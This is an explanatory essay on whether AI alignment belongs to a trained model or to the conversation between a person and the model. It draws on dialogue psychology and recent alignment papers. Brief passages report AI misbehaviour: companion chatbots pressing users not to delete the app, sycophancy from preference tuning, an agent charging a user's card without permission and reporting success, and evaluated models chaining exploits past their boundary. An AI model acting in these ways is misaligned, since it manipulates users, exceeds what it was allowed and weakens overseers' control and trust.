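# Is alignment a property of the model or of the conversation between human and model?

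## Two meanings of alignment and the question between them

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people want or need them to. Researchers usually treat alignment as something a model has once its developer finishes training it. A rival view, which draws on the study of human conversation, holds that a person and a model achieve or lose alignment as they talk. The word makes the dispute confusing, because researchers who study conversation were already using "alignment" in a different sense about a decade before AI researchers adopted it.

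In an invented case, Anna and Ben each have a sore knee, and each takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. They ask the same chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen for a few days. Anna adds that she is on warfarin, and the chatbot replies that taking both drugs raises the risk of serious bleeding and that she should talk to a pharmacist first. Ben mentions only his knee. The chatbot tells him the usual adult dose and reminds him to take ibuprofen with food, and he goes to get some.

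Anna and Ben used the same model. Its answer to Ben was fair given the question he typed, but dangerous for a man in his position. On the model-level view, the model is defective. A better one would have asked Ben what else he was taking, and Anna happened not to expose the fault. Alignment, on this view, is a property of the trained model, and conversations merely reveal it. On the relational view, the failure lies in what Ben and the chatbot didn't say to each other, and alignment is a property of a person and a model interacting that neither has alone.

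Ben's trouble is a common one. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them to name the likely conditions. The three language models in the study, working alone from the full text, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted those same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the user supplied more symptoms later. The models date from 2024 and today's are far stronger, so the figures are better evidence that such a gap can exist than of its current size.

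### Fitting a person's needs and matching a person's words

To call something aligned is to say that it agrees with something else. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) concludes from this that anyone who uses the word has to say which thing should match which. AI researchers give different answers. Some call a system aligned if it reliably carries out the tasks people give it, so they look at its measurable behaviour. Others look at deployed systems in their social setting and ask whether those systems make harmful trends worse. The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 among people who worried that very capable future systems might pursue aims hostile to humans. The question of whether alignment belongs to the model or to the conversation continues this older disagreement about what should be aligned.

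Ben's case falls under a broad definition of alignment: the fit between how an AI system behaves and what its users, and others it affects, want or need. But "want or need" is ambiguous. *AI Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and colleagues, 2023) repeats the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of things an AI might serve, which are a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, interests or values. The chatbot did what Ben asked in his message but failed to serve his interests.

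Psycholinguists, who study how people produce and understand language, use "alignment" to mean dialogue alignment, in which two speakers come to share words, grammar and a picture of the situation they are discussing. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) explains that many of the experiments use a naming game. A partner calls a picture a "coach" rather than a "bus", and the experimenter counts how often the participant later says "coach" too. Such movement, in language or in opinion, is called convergence. It has a direction, since Ben may drift toward the chatbot's wording or the chatbot's replies may drift toward his.

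The way researchers measure conversational alignment shows how far apart the two senses are. In *Talking Past the Machine*, Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026) score each reply in a conversation against the message before it. They average four similarity scores, each from 0 to 1, for shared vocabulary, the rate of small grammatical words, the rate of polite markers such as thanks and hedges, and emotional tone. The average doesn't measure whether the reply is true or helps the user. A chatbot that echoed Ben's words and cheerful tone while giving him advice that could cause a stomach bleed would score well.

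Speakers can also share a whole picture of the world that is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives the example of Fred and Barney, who both take it as settled between them that Napoleon was Greek. Their conversation can still run smoothly. Conversely, a stiff warning in words Ben would never use might have kept him out of hospital.

The two senses are still related. Chen and colleagues describe John, who gives a support agent (an app that helps people change their habits) his ideal exercise schedule and later goes off it. The agent keeps sending reminders based on outdated information until they talk it over, which may well require some dialogue alignment. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, goes further and argues that robust alignment of an AI with human values requires linguistic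 communication. Even if LaCroix is right, communication doesn't guarantee alignment, as the example of Fred and Barney, who communicate very well, shows.

### Common ground and repair

Anna had common ground with the chatbot, and Ben did not. Common ground is what the parties to an activity assume they share. In *Common Ground*, the psychologist Herbert Clark (2025) gives the example of two friends, Ken and Maggy, who agree to meet at the British Museum at noon. He points out that it isn't enough for each to expect to be there. Each must also assume that they both expect this, that they both assume so, and so on without end. Four levels already produce 30 separate propositions for two people (2 + 4 + 8 + 16), and nobody works through those before meeting a friend.

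The philosopher David Lewis found a finite substitute, which rests everything on a piece of public evidence, a basis *b*. A proposition *p* is common ground for a group if three conditions hold:

- each member has the information that *b* holds;
- *b* indicates to each of them that they all have that information;
- *b* indicates to each of them that *p*.

For Ken and Maggy, *b* is their spoken agreement. For Anna, it is the sentence she typed about warfarin, which both she and the model can use. Ben typed no such sentence, so the fact that he takes warfarin could not enter the common ground, however much the model had learned about the drug in training.

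Clark thinks people treat artificial agents as nonstandard partners, under a kind of pretence, and adds that a chatbot has no biography on which to build shared experience. Between humans, though, common ground is a property of the group, not of any single member. If alignment worked the same way, the relational view would be true by definition.

Grounding means establishing common ground, and much of it consists of small checks. In a real exchange that Clark reproduces, Roger stumbles through a question about whether Nina and her husband have a car. Nina asks, "Have a car?" and answers no only after Roger confirms. Her question is a repair, a way for speakers to signal and fix trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. Repair depends on somebody noticing the trouble, but Ben didn't know that warfarin mattered, and his message gave no sign that anything was missing.

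### What training fixes and what a conversation changes

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the developer has the network repeatedly predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous quantity of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. A network trained only this way can plausibly continue almost any text, but it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer, because text often does.

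So developers tune the model. In the classic method, people compare pairs of replies and pick the one they prefer, and a second network, the reward model, learns from their choices to score any reply. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) writes the human judgement as a function *r\**(*x*, *y*), the value of output *y* given input *x*, and the reward model as an estimate of that function. Further training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers now also use AI judges and automatic checks, for instance on mathematics or code, but the basic idea is still to reward good outputs.

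The paper objects that this recipe treats preferences as static and rewards only the model's output, so the human appears mainly as a source of labels. That is a little harsh, because the input *x* can include earlier turns of the conversation. But the formula does score only the reply, not what Ben does after reading it.

Tuning on preferences can also make a model sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters a user beyond what the evidence warrants. A speaker's stance is the position they take on a question and how strongly they hold it. If the people comparing replies tend to prefer those that share their stance, the reward model learns to score such replies higher, and the tuned model learns to produce them. Suppose Ben had written that he was quite sure ibuprofen was safe for him, and the chatbot had dropped a warning it would otherwise have given. The chatbot's stance would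 have converged on Ben's, but its reply would have fit his needs less well.

Once training is over, the weights ordinarily stay fixed until the developer trains a new version. The model computes each token from the weights and the context, which consists of the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, and anything added by a search, a tool or a memory feature. Each message adds to the context, so Anna's mention of warfarin can change every later reply in her conversation without changing the model. If she opens a new chat the next day, the context won't include the warfarin unless the product saved a note about it and puts it back.

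Researchers use the term "scaffold" for everything that surrounds the model in use, including its system prompt, memory, tools and interface. Users experience part of the scaffold as "the model".

### Three claims under one name

People who hold the relational view may be making a causal, evidential or constitutive claim. These claims differ a good deal in strength, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

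The causal claim is that outcomes depend on both the model and the person using it. An experiment would refute it if, with the model held fixed, the results hardly changed with who used it and what they disclosed. Bean and colleagues found nearly the opposite for the models they tested. But someone who thinks alignment is a property of the model can accept the causal claim, just as one can accept that how well a car stops depends on the road and still consider the brakes part of the car.

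The evidential claim is that testing the model alone cannot show that it will be aligned in use. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues for it with two imagined medical services built on identical weights. One passes the user's question straight to the model and returns the first reply. The other has a scaffold that makes the model collect the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. Ben would have been all right with the second service. In the paper's notation, behaviour in use is *B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*), where *M* is the weights, *S* the scaffold and *C* the setting, meaning the users, the task and the oversight. You can't work out *B* from *M* alone unless *S* and *C* are fixed or make no difference.

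The evidential claim would be hard to defend if scores from tests of the model alone reliably predicted how conversations went across many scaffolds and many kinds of user. Vishwarupe and colleagues ran a small trial of this, with 180 transcripts, three models and four scaffolds. Coders rated from 0 to 2 how far the replies helped a user check them. A scaffold written to encourage such help raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2.00 but left GPT-4o's at 0.33. A single score for each model would be misleading here. But how a model responds to a scaffold is itself a fact about the model, and a tester with enough time could measure that response across a wide range of scaffolds and users. The argument rules out drawing broad assurances from a narrow test. People do this often enough for the evidential claim to matter, but the claim doesn't settle whether alignment is a property of the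 model or of the conversation.

The constitutive claim says that alignment consists in a state of the pair. In one sense this is trivially true, since fit is always a relation between two things. Whether a key fits depends on the lock, but once the lock is given, the cut of the key settles whether it turns. To say something more interesting, the relational view has to deny that people's wants are given in the same way. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people construct their preferences partly through interaction, so a system may end up satisfying wants it helped to produce. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI companions that people talk to for months. It argues that user and system shape each other, and that what develops is a feature of the interaction and not of either party. This version of the claim would be much weaker if people's wants turned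 out to be much the same before and after they talked to a model.

Philosophers have debated a claim of this form about how people understand one another. De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher (2010), in *Can social interaction constitute social cognition?*, distinguish interaction as the context of such understanding, as something that enables it, and as part of what it consists in. They draw on an experiment in which two blindfolded players each slide a marker along a line. A player feels the same signal on touching the other's marker, a "shadow" that copies the other's movements, or a fixed object. Even so, 65.9% of clicks landed on the other player's marker and only 23% on the shadow. Players turn back whenever they feel something, so when the two markers meet, both players turn back and meet again. When a player touches a shadow, the other player feels nothing and has no reason to turn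 back. The players' combined movements therefore bring them together, even though neither can tell a partner from a shadow.

In *What's so Special About Interaction in Social Cognition?*, Schönherr (2016) is not persuaded, arguing that each player's habit of turning back and the signals each receives predict everything that happened, so explaining the result requires nothing beyond the two individuals. De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2013), in *Enactivism is not interactionism*, had already qualified their position: interactions depend on individual contributions without being fully determined by them, and interaction plays an essential role in only some cases. Schönherr's standard also applies to chatbots. If one could describe a model's dispositions and a user's dispositions separately, then derive from the two descriptions how well the model would serve that user, the constitutive claim would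 have nothing left to explain.

Strong mutual influence doesn't prove the point either. The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, objecting to the idea that a notebook can be part of someone's mind, pointed out that nerves drive muscles without being part of them. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, answers that close coupling is the best guide to where one system ends and another begins. Neuroscience offers a more practical guide, which *A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency as the guiding principle* illustrates with rats in mazes. Researchers infer that the hippocampus is part of the mechanism of spatial memory because it becomes active when a rat uses that memory, and because suppressing it changes how well the rat finds its way. This guide is fallible, but it suggests what to look for in conversations. If alignment consists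 in shared understanding, then disrupting the understanding should damage the fit, and wherever the fit is good the understanding should be present. Cases of good fit without shared understanding would count against the claim. For example, if every answer about ibuprofen told people on blood thinners to ask a pharmacist first, that warning could have protected Ben even though the model had no information about him.

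## Arguments for and against locating alignment in the conversation

Suppose Ben takes his question about ibuprofen to the two medical services that Vishwarupe and colleagues imagined. Both use the same weights, but only the second has a scaffold that makes the model ask about his other medicines first. Someone who had studied only the weights could not say whether the model would ask Ben about them. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this a non-identifiability argument. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the available data are enough to determine it. For example, you can't work out the total of a sum if you know only one of the numbers in it.

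In their notation, *B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*), behaviour *B* depends on the weights *M*, the scaffold *S* and the setting *C*. If two scaffolds lead to different behaviour with the same weights and setting, any rule that predicts *B* from *M* alone must be wrong for at least one of them, because it gives the same answer for both.

The argument is valid, and it establishes the evidential claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues mostly claim no more than this. They accept that truthfulness on factual questions, for example, is a property of a model and worth measuring, and they object only to what people conclude from the measurement. In places, though, they make a constitutive claim that the argument doesn't support, writing that deployed alignment "is an interactional and system-level phenomenon".

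One argument against locating alignment in the conversation is that the weights still determine a great deal. For a given model, *f* is like an enormous table with a row for each scaffold, a column for each setting and the resulting behaviour in each cell. The weights determine the whole table, though not which cell applies to Ben. A defender of the model-level view can say that alignment means how good the table is, and that the two medical services are two of its cells.

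The example also varies the wrong thing, because only the scaffold differs between the two services, while Ben, his knee and his question stay the same. If that shows that alignment isn't in the weights alone, it suggests that alignment is in the weights and the scaffold together, a product that a company finishes before Ben types anything. Dobbe (2025) goes further in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, drawing on system safety, an engineering discipline with decades of experience of software in dangerous settings, to argue that safety makes sense only for a whole system, including its operators, its users and the aims of the organisation that runs it. By that reasoning, a hospital that installs a chatbot would be part of what is or isn't aligned, and the conversation would be only one of the places where faults appear. An argument for locating alignment in the conversation has to be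 based on the differences between Anna and Ben.

### Two policies and a value

Some notation helps show what the two sides disagree about. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* models joint work as a sequence of actions in which each party responds to the history so far. A simplified version of this model is enough for chat.

A policy is a rule that gives, for any history of the conversation, a probability for each possible next message. Call the user's policy μ and the model's policy π. The weights and the scaffold together produce π, so the two medical services have different policies. The user's policy can depend on things that never appear in the conversation, such as the warfarin in Ben's cupboard. If the user writes *a*₁, the model replies *b*₁, and so on, the probability of a whole conversation τ is a product:

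*P*(τ) = μ(*a*₁) × π(*b*₁ | *a*₁) × μ(*a*₂ | *a*₁, *b*₁) × π(*b*₂ | *a*₁, *b*₁, *a*₂) × …

Give each conversation a value *V*(τ), which is high if things turn out well for the user and for anyone else affected. Multiplying each value by its probability and adding up the results gives the value to expect from this pairing:

*J*(π, μ) = Σ *P*(τ) *V*(τ)

Suppose Ben mentions warfarin unprompted with probability *p*. If he doesn't, the chatbot asks about other medicines with probability *q*, and he answers fully with probability *r*. If the chatbot always warns people who say they take warfarin, Ben gets a warning with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*qr*. With invented values of 0.1 for *p* and 0.9 for *r*, a chatbot that never asks warns him 10% of the time, and one that asks with probability 0.9 warns him about 83% of the time. Anna, whose *p* is 1, gets the warning from either. If a user volunteers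 as little as Ben and also skips most questions, with *r* at 0.2, the chatbot that asks warns them only about 26% of the time.

The benefit of improving the chatbot therefore depends on who uses it. We can't sensibly say what share of the warning is due to the chatbot and what share to Ben, just as we can't say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. This example illustrates the causal claim, which everyone can accept.

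On the model-level view, alignment is a property of π, which is aligned if *J*(π, μ) is high across its likely users or, on a stricter version, if *J* never falls very low for any of them. On the relational view, π has no alignment by itself. Anna and the chatbot have one value of *J*, Ben and the chatbot have another, and an average over users summarises these pairs without being a property of the chatbot alone. So far the dispute is mostly about wording, since the two sides can agree on every value of *J*.

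Some properties belong to pairs by definition. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* defines complementarity as a case where two parties do better together than either would alone. The people in Bean and colleagues' experiment fell well short of it, doing far worse with the models than the models did by themselves. But even complementarity follows from the two policies and the value, so the notation supports the model-level side more than it might seem to. Because *P*(τ) is a product, someone with full descriptions of Ben and the chatbot could predict whatever happens between them, which is the standard that Schönherr set. This holds even when they influence each other strongly. If the chatbot's friendly tone makes Ben more trusting, μ gives different probabilities to his later messages after a friendly history, but μ itself hasn't changed. A relational theorist might object that nobody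 has a policy in this sense, because there is no fact today about what Ben would type on the fortieth turn of every conversation he might have. That may be right, but it is hard to see how anyone would test it.

The relational view has a stronger case when it comes to *V*. The formula takes the value of a conversation as given, but a conversation can change what the user wants. Let *V*₀ score conversations by what the user wanted beforehand and *V*₁ by what the user wants afterwards. If the two scores differ, a model can do well on *V*₁ by changing the user, as a companion app would if its users came to want nothing but the app. *Constructive Alignment* argues more generally that no definition of alignment that relies on expressed preferences can distinguish a system that respects people from one that gets its results by shaping what they come to want.

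### What the relational proposals claim

In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue that a long relationship with a chatbot changes what people want and how they judge what they get, which makes alignment "a non-stationary target". Developers ordinarily assume that both are stable and independent of the system. The paper therefore proposes socioaffective alignment, which means aligning an AI system with human goals while taking into account how the system and the user's social and emotional life affect each other. It defines "social reward hacking" as the use of social cues to win longer conversations or better ratings at the expense of the user's long-term wellbeing. For example, Replika's companion chatbots have tried to talk users out of deleting the app.

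Always using *V*₀ would be too simple, because a user who is glad to have changed might reasonably reject the standard they started with. Kirk and colleagues think a good assistant might help people become more like who they want to be, even if this sometimes causes discomfort now. They suggest designing systems that help users notice patterns they would not endorse on reflection. They are making a causal claim about influence and an evidential claim that evaluators must study a system within its relationships, but they still treat the AI system as the thing being aligned. They also point out that most research on how people respond to computers relies on single sessions, so it provides little evidence about how far people's wants change over months. *Alignment Is Not Enough* makes the full constitutive claim, and rejects the assumption that there is an AI system to align and a separate human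 whose preferences define alignment.

Other proposals concern how people use a system. In *Interactive AI Alignment*, Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) observe that people now describe the result they want and leave the steps to the AI. They distinguish specification alignment (agreement on what the AI should do), process alignment (agreement on how it should do it) and evaluation alignment (the user's ability to check and understand the result). Someone who types "Write a TODO app" hasn't said which programming language to use or whether people should be able to delete tasks. A coding assistant can write back with a specification, say which libraries it plans to use, and let the user try out the finished code. Evaluation alignment can fail even when the result is correct, because the user may be unable to check it. Twelve referees spent four years on a machine-assisted proof of the Kepler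 conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, and concluded that they could not certify it.

All of this requires only the causal claim. Terry and colleagues say they are interested in how users can align an AI while using it, rather than in aligning the model, and they largely set aside deceptive AI and other safety topics. Someone who thinks alignment is a property of the model could read their scheme as a list of things a good model and interface should help with.

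Long and Chilton (2026), in *SPEAR*, apply the same scheme to agents, AI systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. They also ask what an agent should carry over from earlier use and how users should adjust their trust in it. They make the constitutive claim outright, defining alignment as "the ongoing, interactive process" through which people and AI systems build and repair shared understanding, a suitable division of control, and reliance that matches what the system can do.

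In one of Long and Chilton's examples, a user asks an agent to book a flight. The company's payment account has expired, so the agent charges the user's own card without asking and reports, "Your flight is booked. All set." The agent booked the right flight, but the user hadn't given it permission to choose how to pay. The example shows that finishing a task isn't enough for alignment. It is weaker evidence for the definition, because you can also describe the fault as the agent's tendency not to ask, which its developer could try to train away. Ben's case also poses a problem for the definition, because a standard warning about blood thinners in every answer would keep him safe with hardly any shared understanding. Long and Chilton could say that this is good design but not yet alignment, but then alignment is no longer what Ben most needs from a chatbot.

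Long and Chilton take the idea that users also adapt partly from Hua Shen and colleagues, who reviewed more than 400 papers. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, that review describes alignment as a feedback loop between fitting AI to people and fitting people to AI. Hardly anyone would deny the causal claim that such a loop exists. But anyone who makes the constitutive claim that alignment consists in the loop has to say which human adaptations count. Long and Chilton are wary on this point. A user who comes to expect an agent without reliable memory to remember a preference has adapted to the agent and is worse off. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) also calls alignment two-way and warns that people may drift away from their own ideals, yet it describes interaction as key to reaching "an aligned state". That description makes conversation the means to alignment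 and leaves open whose state it is.

Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context*, define conversational alignment as encoding conversational values and goals "into AI models", which makes it a property of the model, even if it shows only in conversation. They ask whether language models follow the norms of human conversation, which include keeping track of common ground and of the question that a discussion is meant to settle. For example, if two friends are choosing a restaurant and one says that her knee hurts, the other understands that the restaurant should be nearby. Sterken and Kirkpatrick suspect that the design of current models may prevent full conversational alignment. One can therefore locate alignment in the model and still think that being good at conversation is a large part of what a model needs.

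### The case for the model

People who hold the model-level view can treat alignment as a fixed model's disposition to respond well across a wide range of users and situations. Sugar's solubility is a similar disposition. We define it by what sugar does in water, but sugar is soluble even when it is dry.

Judging conversations one at a time can miss differences in alignment between models. Suppose two chatbots have given the same replies in every conversation so far, but one of them would help to empty a stranger's bank account if the user claimed to be a police officer. No conversation has gone wrong yet, but that chatbot is still worse than the other, and its developer would want to know that before a fraudster found out. Someone who locates alignment in the conversation can count possible conversations as well as actual ones. But an account of how a model would behave with every possible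 user is a description of the model.

There is little evidence on how stable such dispositions are. Vishwarupe and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 helped users check its answers about as much whether or not the question left something out, which they call a learned disposition. But the right scaffold substantially raised the score for this behavior.

The best relational reply is that some dispositions depend on the surroundings. A key loses its power to open a door when someone changes the lock, even though the key is the same. A model's users change too. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* describes a developer who relies on a coding assistant, grows cautious after it makes mistakes, and relaxes again after a reliable stretch. Long and Chilton imagine a traveller who used to read the whole itinerary and now checks only the summary. An error that the traveller would have caught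 in the first month may get through in the sixth, so *J* can fall while π stays the same. Certifying a model once is therefore not enough. But we can say that the key is unchanged and no longer fits, and we can describe a model in the same way without losing anything.

Another defence of the model-level view uses a different definition of alignment. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. This is now called intent alignment, and Chen and colleagues start from the same definition. By this standard, the chatbot may have been aligned with Ben all along, because it was trying to help but lacked a fact. The definition separates bad aims from ignorance, which need different remedies. A better understanding of people would help a system that was trying to serve them, but would make a system with other aims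 more dangerous.

Chen and colleagues' own scheme helps show what intent alignment leaves out. They distinguish the match between an agent's support and what the user needs from the match between the agent's picture of the user and the user's picture of himself. John's agent has an outdated picture of him, so it sends reminders he doesn't want. Both matches fail, yet the agent could still be trying to do what John wants. This distinction resolves some of the disagreement, because intent could be a property of the model while fit, in the broad sense, also depends on John.

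Relational theorists can answer that the hard part is working out what John wants. In the dialogue that Chen and colleagues sketch, John says he doesn't like his schedule, the agent asks whether he has lost his motivation, and he turns out to want more variety and to like the idea of swimming. He may not have known this until the agent asked. That is a good reason to build agents that ask such questions, but it doesn't show that the trying happens outside the agent, since an agent that is trying to do what John wants will also try to help him find out what that is.

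Another, more practical argument for the model-level view is that developers need something they can train, test and answer for, and they can't train a user like Ben. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* replaces the usual reward for a single output with a reward for the whole interaction, which depends on what both parties do, but it still maximises that reward over the AI's policy alone. In the simpler notation, the developer looks for the π that makes *J*(π, μ) as high as possible for the people who will use the model. Models are also easier to compare than conversations. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that testing a model on fixed inputs is cheap, repeatable and comparable between laboratories, but reply that people have too often put comparability ahead of measuring the right thing.

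Rewarding the whole conversation instead of single replies would still change what developers train. A reply that a user likes in the moment may lead to too much reliance later, and a clarifying question that the user finds tiresome may keep the whole task from failing. Developers who rewarded only the reply would train the model not to ask such questions. So the relational view can be right about what to reward even if the model is what training changes. Developers can also change the scaffold and the interface.

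### Whether a chatbot can be a party to alignment

Long and Chilton speak of negotiating alignment after deployment. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that the human has no one to negotiate with. The argument relies on the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting something means taking on a commitment. Other people may ask for your reasons, hold you to what follows from your statement and object if you had no right to make it. In this sense, speakers keep score of one another. Fenoglio argues that only the human keeps score in a chat with a language model. The human decides whether a reply is correct, humans bear the consequences of acting on it, and a reply that no human ever reads has no standing. More capable models would not change this, because keeping score depends on one's position in a social practice, not on skill.

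The argument is a problem for both views. If a language model has no goals, as Fenoglio maintains, then it cannot be trying to do what anyone wants, so intent alignment cannot apply to it. It also cannot reach an understanding with a person if it undertakes no commitments. Fenoglio describes alignment as "constraint engineering" and compares the ways training goes wrong to metal fatigue, which is a real property of an aeroplane even though the aeroplane has no goals. Yet Fenoglio also calls misalignment "relational and receiver-side", because it is a mismatch between what the machine produces and what people expect of it.

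This weakens both positions less than it seems to. The argument from dispositions never required a model with wants. A wing has none, and metal fatigue is still a matter of how it will behave under load. Nor does every relational view require a partner with commitments. The blindfolded players in the experiment that De Jaegher and colleagues discuss made no promises, and they kept finding each other because their movements were coupled. If Fenoglio is right, we have to give up the idea that alignment is an agreement that binds both parties. Even that is hard to test, since Fenoglio says that no behaviour could show that a system has this kind of standing, and leaves open whether future institutions might confer it.

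### Agents that act alone and people outside the conversation

An agent may work for hours after a single instruction. In the two-policy picture, the user's policy then supplies only the opening message, and the rest of the product consists of the agent's actions and the responses of files, websites and other programs. Fenoglio discusses an incident that OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, made public in July 2026. Models pursuing a narrow benchmark objective in an evaluation chained together exploits that nobody had foreseen and went beyond their intended boundary before human monitors stepped in. This failure is hard to attribute to any conversation.

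Fenoglio answers that a human was involved throughout, because people set the objective, configured the permissions and drew the boundary. Fenoglio calls what happened "unsupervised execution" and argues that calling it autonomy excuses those people. Long and Chilton would add that a well-designed agent knows when to act, ask, defer or pause, so that the user gets a turn when one is needed. Both replies are reasonable as far as they go. But if an agent pauses at the right moment on its four-hundredth step while the user is away, it does so because of how its developer trained it and what its scaffold requires. As people delegate more, the outcome depends more on π, and a theory of conversation has less material to work with.

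A related difficulty is that a conversation can harm people outside it. A fraudster and a chatbot drafting a letter to a pensioner may share a clear picture of the task, repair every misunderstanding, and produce exactly the letter the fraudster wanted. If alignment covers everyone whom a system affects, this is a serious failure of alignment, and better grounding between the two would only make the letter more convincing. The broad definition requires *V* to include the pensioner's interests, but she has no policy in the product and no turn in which to object. Someone else therefore has to build concern for her into the system beforehand, usually by training the model to refuse. Relational theorists could widen the relation to include her, but their position would then be closer to Dobbe's than to one about conversations.

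### Who is responsible if alignment lies in the pair

If alignment is a property of the human and the model together, both may seem responsible when it fails. Ben, who is in hospital, would then be partly responsible for the failure. A company might find this version of the relational view convenient because it shifts some of the blame to the user.

It doesn't follow, because where a failure lies and who should answer for it are separate questions. A collision involves two cars, but one driver may be entirely to blame. Responsibility depends more on what people knew and what they could have done about it. In the earlier formula, *p* + (1 − *p*)*qr*, the developer and the operator of the service control *q*, the chance that the chatbot asks about other medicines. Ben controls *p* and *r*, but he didn't know that warfarin mattered. The developer could have known that people like him are common.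 In more than half of the conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message left out necessary information.

Fenoglio insists that responsibility always stays with humans, which helps counter the excuse that "the AI did it". But Fenoglio gives both users and institutions the duty to check what a model produces. That duty is too broad for this case, because Ben could not have checked an answer whose only defect was a missing warning he didn't know to look for.

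The model-level view also gives developers an excuse. A developer that answers only for its weights can truthfully say that the same model asks about medicines when another company's scaffold prompts it to. Long and Chilton ask what agents may decide and on whose authority, and the same question applies to the companies. Someone chose to sell Ben the service that doesn't ask about medicines, and that choice is not part of the weights or the conversation.

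## Experiments on how people come to share words and meanings

The relational view's idea of joint achievement comes from human conversation, in which two speakers can develop a way of talking that neither used before. Psychologists have studied this process since the 1960s, usually by giving pairs of people a puzzle that they can solve only by talking. They agree that partners often come to share words for things, but disagree about whether this happens because people keep track of what their partner knows or mainly because words they have just heard are easier to say.

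### The maze game and the interactive alignment model

Garrod and Anderson (1987), in *Saying what you mean in dialogue*, describe a game in which two players in separate rooms looked at the same maze on their screens and told each other where they were in it. Pickering and Garrod (2004) reproduce part of one game in *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue*. Player A gives a position as "two along from the bottom one up". Player B asks which side, then restates the position as one along and one up, and A agrees. Some thirty turns later, B still places A one along, while A insists on two. A was counting the boxes of the maze, while B was counting the links between them.

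Partners generally came to picture the maze in the same way, even if that way was odd. Some pairs treated it as a collection of shapes, such as an "upside down T shape" or a "right turn indicator", while others treated it as a network of paths. They seldom discussed which scheme to use. They also tended to use each word with only one meaning. A pair that used "row" for numbered levels, as in "the fourth row", would call the lowest level "the bottom line" and avoid "the bottom row".

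Pickering and Garrod's interactive alignment model is meant to explain how people come to share words and meanings with so little negotiation. It starts from priming, in which understanding an expression activates representations in the listener's mind and makes them easier to use when the listener speaks. This works only if people use the same representations for understanding and speaking, an assumption Pickering and Garrod call parity. The process is automatic and largely unconscious, so the listener doesn't have to decide to copy the speaker.

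Priming operates at each level of language. Dutch speakers who heard "At what time do you close?" tended to answer "At five o'clock", while those who heard the question without "at" tended to leave it out. The best-known evidence for grammar comes from *Syntactic co-ordination in dialogue* (Branigan, Pickering and Cleland, 2000). Two people took turns describing pictures to each other, but one of them secretly worked for the experimenters and followed a script. The real participant tended to describe the next picture with whichever construction the script had just used, either "the cowboy offering the robber the banana" or "the cowboy offering the banana to the robber". The effect was much larger than priming in people who produce sentences on their own.

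In Pickering and Garrod's model of dialogue, alignment at one level increases alignment at others. Participants in the picture experiment copied the grammar considerably more often when they were also using the same verb. Pickering and Garrod's explanation is that hearing "giving the book to the clown" activates both the verb "give" and its construction in memory and strengthens the link between them, so a person who then uses "give" tends to use the same construction. Similar meanings also make people more likely to copy grammar. People were more likely to say "the sheep that's red" after hearing "the goat that's red" than after "the book that's red".

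In the last step, shared language leads to shared situation models, which are people's mental pictures of what is under discussion, including where things are, what causes what, and who is involved. If B keeps using A's expressions in A's sense, B will come to picture the maze as A does. The players stop adjusting to each other only when what each one says fits the other's current picture. In principle, one player could picture the maze as shapes, know that the other pictures it as paths, and translate back and forth, but that player would have to keep two pictures of everything.

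People can share a situation model without sharing a stance. Two people can disagree about whether the Conservatives or Labour should govern Britain only if they mean the same parties and have roughly the same idea of their politics.

### Clark's account and the tangram experiments

Herbert Clark puts more emphasis on cooperation. In *Grounding in communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) imagine Alan telling Barbara about "my dogs", meaning his feet. For Barbara to understand him, they both have to keep track of their common ground as it changes from moment to moment.

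Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, describe how people agree on a way to refer to something. One person offers a description, and the other accepts it by saying "okay", nodding, or letting the conversation continue. If the listener doesn't accept it, the two repair, expand or replace the description until both are satisfied, while trying to keep their combined effort low. Repair fails if the listener misunderstands without noticing.

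Their experiment used 12 tangrams, abstract black figures each made from the same seven simple shapes. Eight pairs of Stanford students took part, with a screen between partners. The director had the figures in a particular order and had to get the matcher to arrange an identical set the same way. They could talk as much as they liked, and they did the task six times with a new order each time. Directors averaged 41 words and 3.7 turns per figure on the first trial, and 8 words and about one turn on the sixth. One director began with "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" and ended with "the ice skater". In a later experiment, reported in Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (1992), one pair went from 54 words and six turns for a figure to four words and two turns.

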